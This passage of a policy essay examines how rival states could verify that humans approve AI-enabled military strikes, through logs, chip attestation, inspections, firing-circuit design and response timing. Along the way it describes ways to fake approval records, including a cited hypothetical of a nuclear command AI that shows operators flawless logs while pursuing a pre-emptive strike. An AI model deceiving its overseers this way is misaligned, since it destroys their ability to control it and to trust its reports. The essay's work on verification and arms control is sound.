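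The simplest way to cheat is to have an officer approve everything, because her approvals would produce a perfect record. Someone else could also use her key, and Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove who gave a command. A hash protects a false record as well as it protects a true one. Fujimoto and Benz imagine a nuclear command AI that shows its operators flawless logs while it works towards a pre-emptive strike. A state could also attack with a weapon it had never registered.

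If the record began with the alarm, the time stamps could expose an officer who approves everything. An approval two seconds after the alarm would suggest that she had hardly reviewed it. Gubrud and Altmann's main record starts just before the command, so it would need to start earlier.

Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, suggested that inspectors might also open some records at random, without waiting for an incident. If a tenth of a state's attacks lacked approval, a random check of 20 records would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one unapproved attack, while a check of five would have about a 41% chance. But inspectors can sample only attacks that have already happened, and two states at peace may have made none.

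### Attested software and tamper-evident hardware

Attestation is a way for a computer to prove which software it is running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the features it needs. Secure boot makes a chip start only with approved system software, and a secret key inside the chip lets it sign messages that its owner can't forge. A weapon's computer could then send a signed report that it was running an agreed version of its software that waits for human approval. Another feature, Confidential Computing, would let a rival test the program without seeing its code.

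The report would show what was running on that chip at that moment. A state could cheat by putting a second, unreported chip in the weapon, or by extracting the key. It could also leave the reported program untouched but feed it false approvals from another program. If Confidential Computing fails, the state's secret software could be exposed.

Recent papers differ on how soon attestation could work. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers it a near-term option for showing which model produced an output, and expects companies could comply with a regulator's demand for it within two to three years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says attestation good enough for governance still needs research and development on AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) doubts that existing hardware is secure enough for use between states. The two-to-three-year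 estimate is for companies that answer to a regulator, whereas a state that wanted to cheat would have the chip in its own laboratory, where its intelligence service could spend years attacking it.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) tested a prototype that comes close to what an approval log would need. The prototype linked attested AI services to a log. The messages that reached an outside receiver matched the log, and the system had logged a report before delivering it. A weapon could similarly log an approval before firing. But the prototype ran on cooperating computers, and no enemy was trying to jam it.

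China would also have reason to distrust an American chip used to verify American software. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explores how to record the data entering and leaving a group of AI computers without a processor that both sides trust. Such a method would remove one obstacle to verification, at least in data centres.

Most of this research concerns data centres. Baker and colleagues cover work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months, and note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. A drone, for example, may carry only one chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studied the electrical current drawn by an Nvidia chip, including when someone hid model training among its declared work. Current is unlikely to reveal a missing approval, because a targeting program does nearly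 the same calculations whether or not it then waits for an officer to approve the target.

### Observed exercises

The Vienna Document, a European military transparency agreement, requires states to invite foreign observers to exercises with at least 13,000 troops. Similar visits could let Chinese officers watch an American air-defence unit handle simulated alarms. The officers would learn whether the unit had trained people, working consoles and a procedure for refusing. They could also choose when a hold order came, so the hosts couldn't rehearse it.

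A state that let its rival inspect its systems could still switch on the human approval step for the visit and remove it afterwards. It would also reveal its tactics, and above all how long its officers take to decide. An attacker would then know how fast it had to act.

A state that planned to fight without human approval would have to practise doing so. Gubrud and Altmann argue that powerful autonomous weapons need large-scale testing that would be difficult to hide. Their argument applies well to drone swarms, which have to be tested outdoors. It is much weaker for cyber weapons and target-ranking software, which a state can test in a closed building.

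### Designs that make approval unavoidable

*AI Verification*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, proposes inspecting only "verification zones", the parts of a system that AI must not control, such as those that fire the weapon. Suppose a launcher's firing circuit gets its power through a switch that a person must hold down, and no data cable reaches the switch. An inspector could trace the wiring without learning how the software chooses targets.

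*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) lists a similar separation, in which a model's output cannot directly trigger force, among four properties a system needs for people to keep authority over it. People must also be able to reject the output and see which model and data produced it, and the system must send doubtful cases to a higher level. An inspector could confirm the separation from the wiring, but the other three properties depend mostly on software and on how officers behave.

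After the inspectors leave, the state could fit a small motor to the switch. A seal that breaks when someone opens the casing would reveal this only at the next visit. Officers could also hold the switch down throughout a crisis. The inspection would show a rival which circuit to cut.

Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that coded locks on nuclear weapons control whether an individual can fire a weapon but don't restrain the armed force as a whole. A government that had shown its rival the locks could still give every commander the codes.

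Storing warheads away from their missiles, as China did for decades, is a cruder design but easier for a rival to check. Loading the warheads takes vehicles, guards and time, so satellites or spies may detect it. But the rival could attack before the crews finished.

### Response times

A weapon that reacts faster than any person could must be acting by itself. A Lawfare article suggests that this difference in speed could help verify arms control. If a group of drones changes targets within a tenth of a second of losing one, nobody approved the new target. A rival can see this without an inspection, and the drones' owner reveals nothing beyond what is visible in battle.

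Slow reactions prove much less, because software can be programmed to wait. A state could add a random delay of five to ten seconds to make its drones look as if people were steering them. It would lose the speed of automation, but it could remove the delay in a war. An observer also may not know when the drones first detected their target, in which case she can't tell how long the decision took.

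Response times can therefore show that a claim of human approval is false, but they can't confirm that a person decided. Even a fast reaction may be lawful if the agreement exempts defensive guns, as the one Gubrud and Altmann propose would. Their agreement would require such a gun to delay firing for as long as was safe so that a person could decide, and an outsider could hardly judge how long that was.

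### Before, during and after a crisis

Before a crisis, a rival can watch exercises, inspect switches and read signed software reports if the other side agrees. It can also use spies, or hear from an engineer who objects to removing the approval step. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and intelligence the methods closest to ready, though they can't say how well these would work. All of this evidence comes from peacetime, and a new software version could quickly make it useless.

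Almost no new evidence can arrive during the four minutes at the air base. Weapons could in principle continuously send a signed signal that their human approval step was still on. But a jammed antenna would then look like a decision to remove people, and the rival would know from the signal when it still had time to strike. Baker and colleagues suggest that a state with doubtful evidence could ask for clarification, investigate, demand closer inspection or seek a temporary pause, but all of these take longer than four minutes.

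Only checks made after an attack can show who approved it. Investigators can then open sealed records, examine wreckage and compare times. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI data centres, where some checks catch forbidden work as it runs and others catch false declarations later.

### Whether late evidence can change what states expect

Evidence found after an attack can still influence the decision to attack, if a government expects to be punished for what investigators find. In the starting air-base case, a state that expects its rival to act gets 4.5 by acting and −2.5 by waiting. If an unapproved strike would lose it 10 in trade and allies when discovered, and investigators would discover it half the time, the expected penalty is 5, which lowers the 4.5 to −0.5. The state should then wait if it is more than 20% sure that its rival will wait. Without the penalty,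 it would need to be more than 70% sure. If investigators would succeed 80% of the time, the payoff from acting falls to −3.5, and the state should wait whatever it expects its rival to do.

In the prisoner's dilemma version, an expected penalty of 5 for defecting turns the game into an assurance game, but each side would need to be about 87% sure that the other will cooperate before it is worth cooperating itself.

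These results depend on a penalty that can still be imposed after the war. Gubrud thinks proof after the fact should be enough to deter violations. That is plausible for a drone attack in a border dispute, where the two states will still be trading with each other the following year, but much less plausible for a nuclear first strike, which might leave nobody able to punish it.

The penalty might also encourage careless approvals. A state that would be penalized for a missing approval, but not for a thoughtless one, has a good reason to keep an officer who approves within a second. Its records would be in order, but its rival would be no safer. The rule would have to require a minimum review time as well as an approval.

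Evidence that arrives after an incident is more useful when the same two states have many small encounters. If their drones collide or exchange fire several times a year and the records are reliable each time, each side learns something about whether humans make the other's decisions before the next crisis. These records are weaker evidence about a large war, because a government might keep people in charge of small incidents but plan to remove them in a large war.

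### What *Demonstrating Restraint* proposes

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They worry that a rival who expected such a threat might attack first. Their question is broader than human control, but the difficulty is the same, because a government that planned to break its word would also try to look restrained.

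In a simple model, a signal that costs the same whatever the government does later, such as money already spent, can't reassure a rival, because an aggressive government would gladly pay it to avoid being attacked while still vulnerable. A signal that creates a penalty for breaking the promise can work, but only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking it. The usual embarrassment over a broken promise would be far too small a penalty if breaking it let one country dominate the rest. Intentions may also change when new people take office or when domination becomes possible.

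Several of their proposals concern who decides. If the government ever removed an AI model's safeguards, it could require monitoring and audits and limit the model to as few users as possible. It could also revise Directive 3000.09, though a rival might read a revision as a sign that new weapons were coming. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, including a covert one. Foreign governments can read American law, so they could check this commitment more easily than they could check any software.

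The wording of such a law would matter. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. A first strike by AI-run weapons might involve no soldiers and end in an hour, so this definition might not cover it. A president could also break the law and consult Congress too late to help the state that was attacked.

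Patell and Guest's "active shields" would be weapons that can't fire until an enemy has attacked. They would reassure a rival by limiting human choice, since even a president who wanted to strike first couldn't use them. But software would have to determine whether an attack had happened, and either side might deceive it. A weapon that switches itself off outside a set area is more practical, because it only has to determine its own location. Other proposals, such as placing AI chips in a country that could seize them if Washington broke its promise, concern a state's intentions, not whether a person approves each attack.

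### When partial evidence is enough

Patell and Guest think a rival may doubt that the United States could dominate it or would want to, in which case modest reassurance, rather than certainty, could be enough to prevent an attack. Gubrud and Altmann add that states regularly respect some agreements that have no means of verification, such as the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers.

The argument holds in the starting air-base case if the two sides already trust each other somewhat. Suppose one side is 60% sure that its rival's systems wait, and the rival then admits inspectors. If 90% of governments whose systems wait would admit inspectors, and 55% of those whose systems don't wait would too, that side becomes 71% sure, just above the 70% it needs. A side that was only 40% sure would become 52% sure and should still act.

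Partial evidence is not enough when the officers are poor judges. If they err 20% of the time, each side must be at least 99% sure that humans decide on the other side, and a side that starts at 60% would need about nine independent pieces of evidence as good as that inspection. The methods described here aren't independent, because a state that fakes an exercise can also fake a record. A state that has dispersed its aircraft and cut its loss from 20 to 8 doesn't need evidence that its rival's humans decide.

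In a prisoner's dilemma, better evidence that humans decide can be harmful, because an attacker with proof that the other side takes four minutes to decide knows how long it has. Cheating on the ban on blinding laser weapons never offered so large a reward, which is one reason to doubt that a ban on fast strikes would hold as well without verification. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country might insist on human control in its rival's forces for its own safety. That seems right, but a state can want proof from its rival and still be reluctant to provide its own.

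### What a rival can check today

| Commitment | Can a rival check it today? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Giving notice of exercises and answering a hotline | Yes, by watching and by making test calls | Regular tests at inconvenient hours |
| Storing warheads away from missiles | Partly, with satellites and spies | Inspections |
| Consulting a legislature before a first strike | The law, but not whether leaders will obey it | Wording that covers short attacks without soldiers |
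| Human approval for one type of weapon | No, except when a very fast reaction disproves it | Sealed records and inspected firing circuits |
| Human approval before software enters a warning network | No, though the owner may find the intrusion | Sealed records that the attacker agrees to open |
| A human decision to use nuclear weapons, as agreed in Lima | No | Agreed limits on automatic launch, and inspected locks |
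| Human involvement in "major" operations, as Bessent described it | No, because nobody has defined it | A list of actions that need approval |

Inspections of Russian and American nuclear forces lost their legal basis when the New START treaty expired in February 2026, and China has never accepted comparable inspections. Sealed records for one type of armed drone would be a more modest start, because the two rival governments could exclude their nuclear forces.

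The two governments could also gain experience from checks on AI chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to locate a chip by timing its replies to trusted computers. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is less than 300 kilometres away. The paper suggests that export controls could serve as a trial for later international agreements. Both governments would learn from such a trial how to handle a suspicious result, but a chip's location doesn't show whether anyone approves what the chip does.
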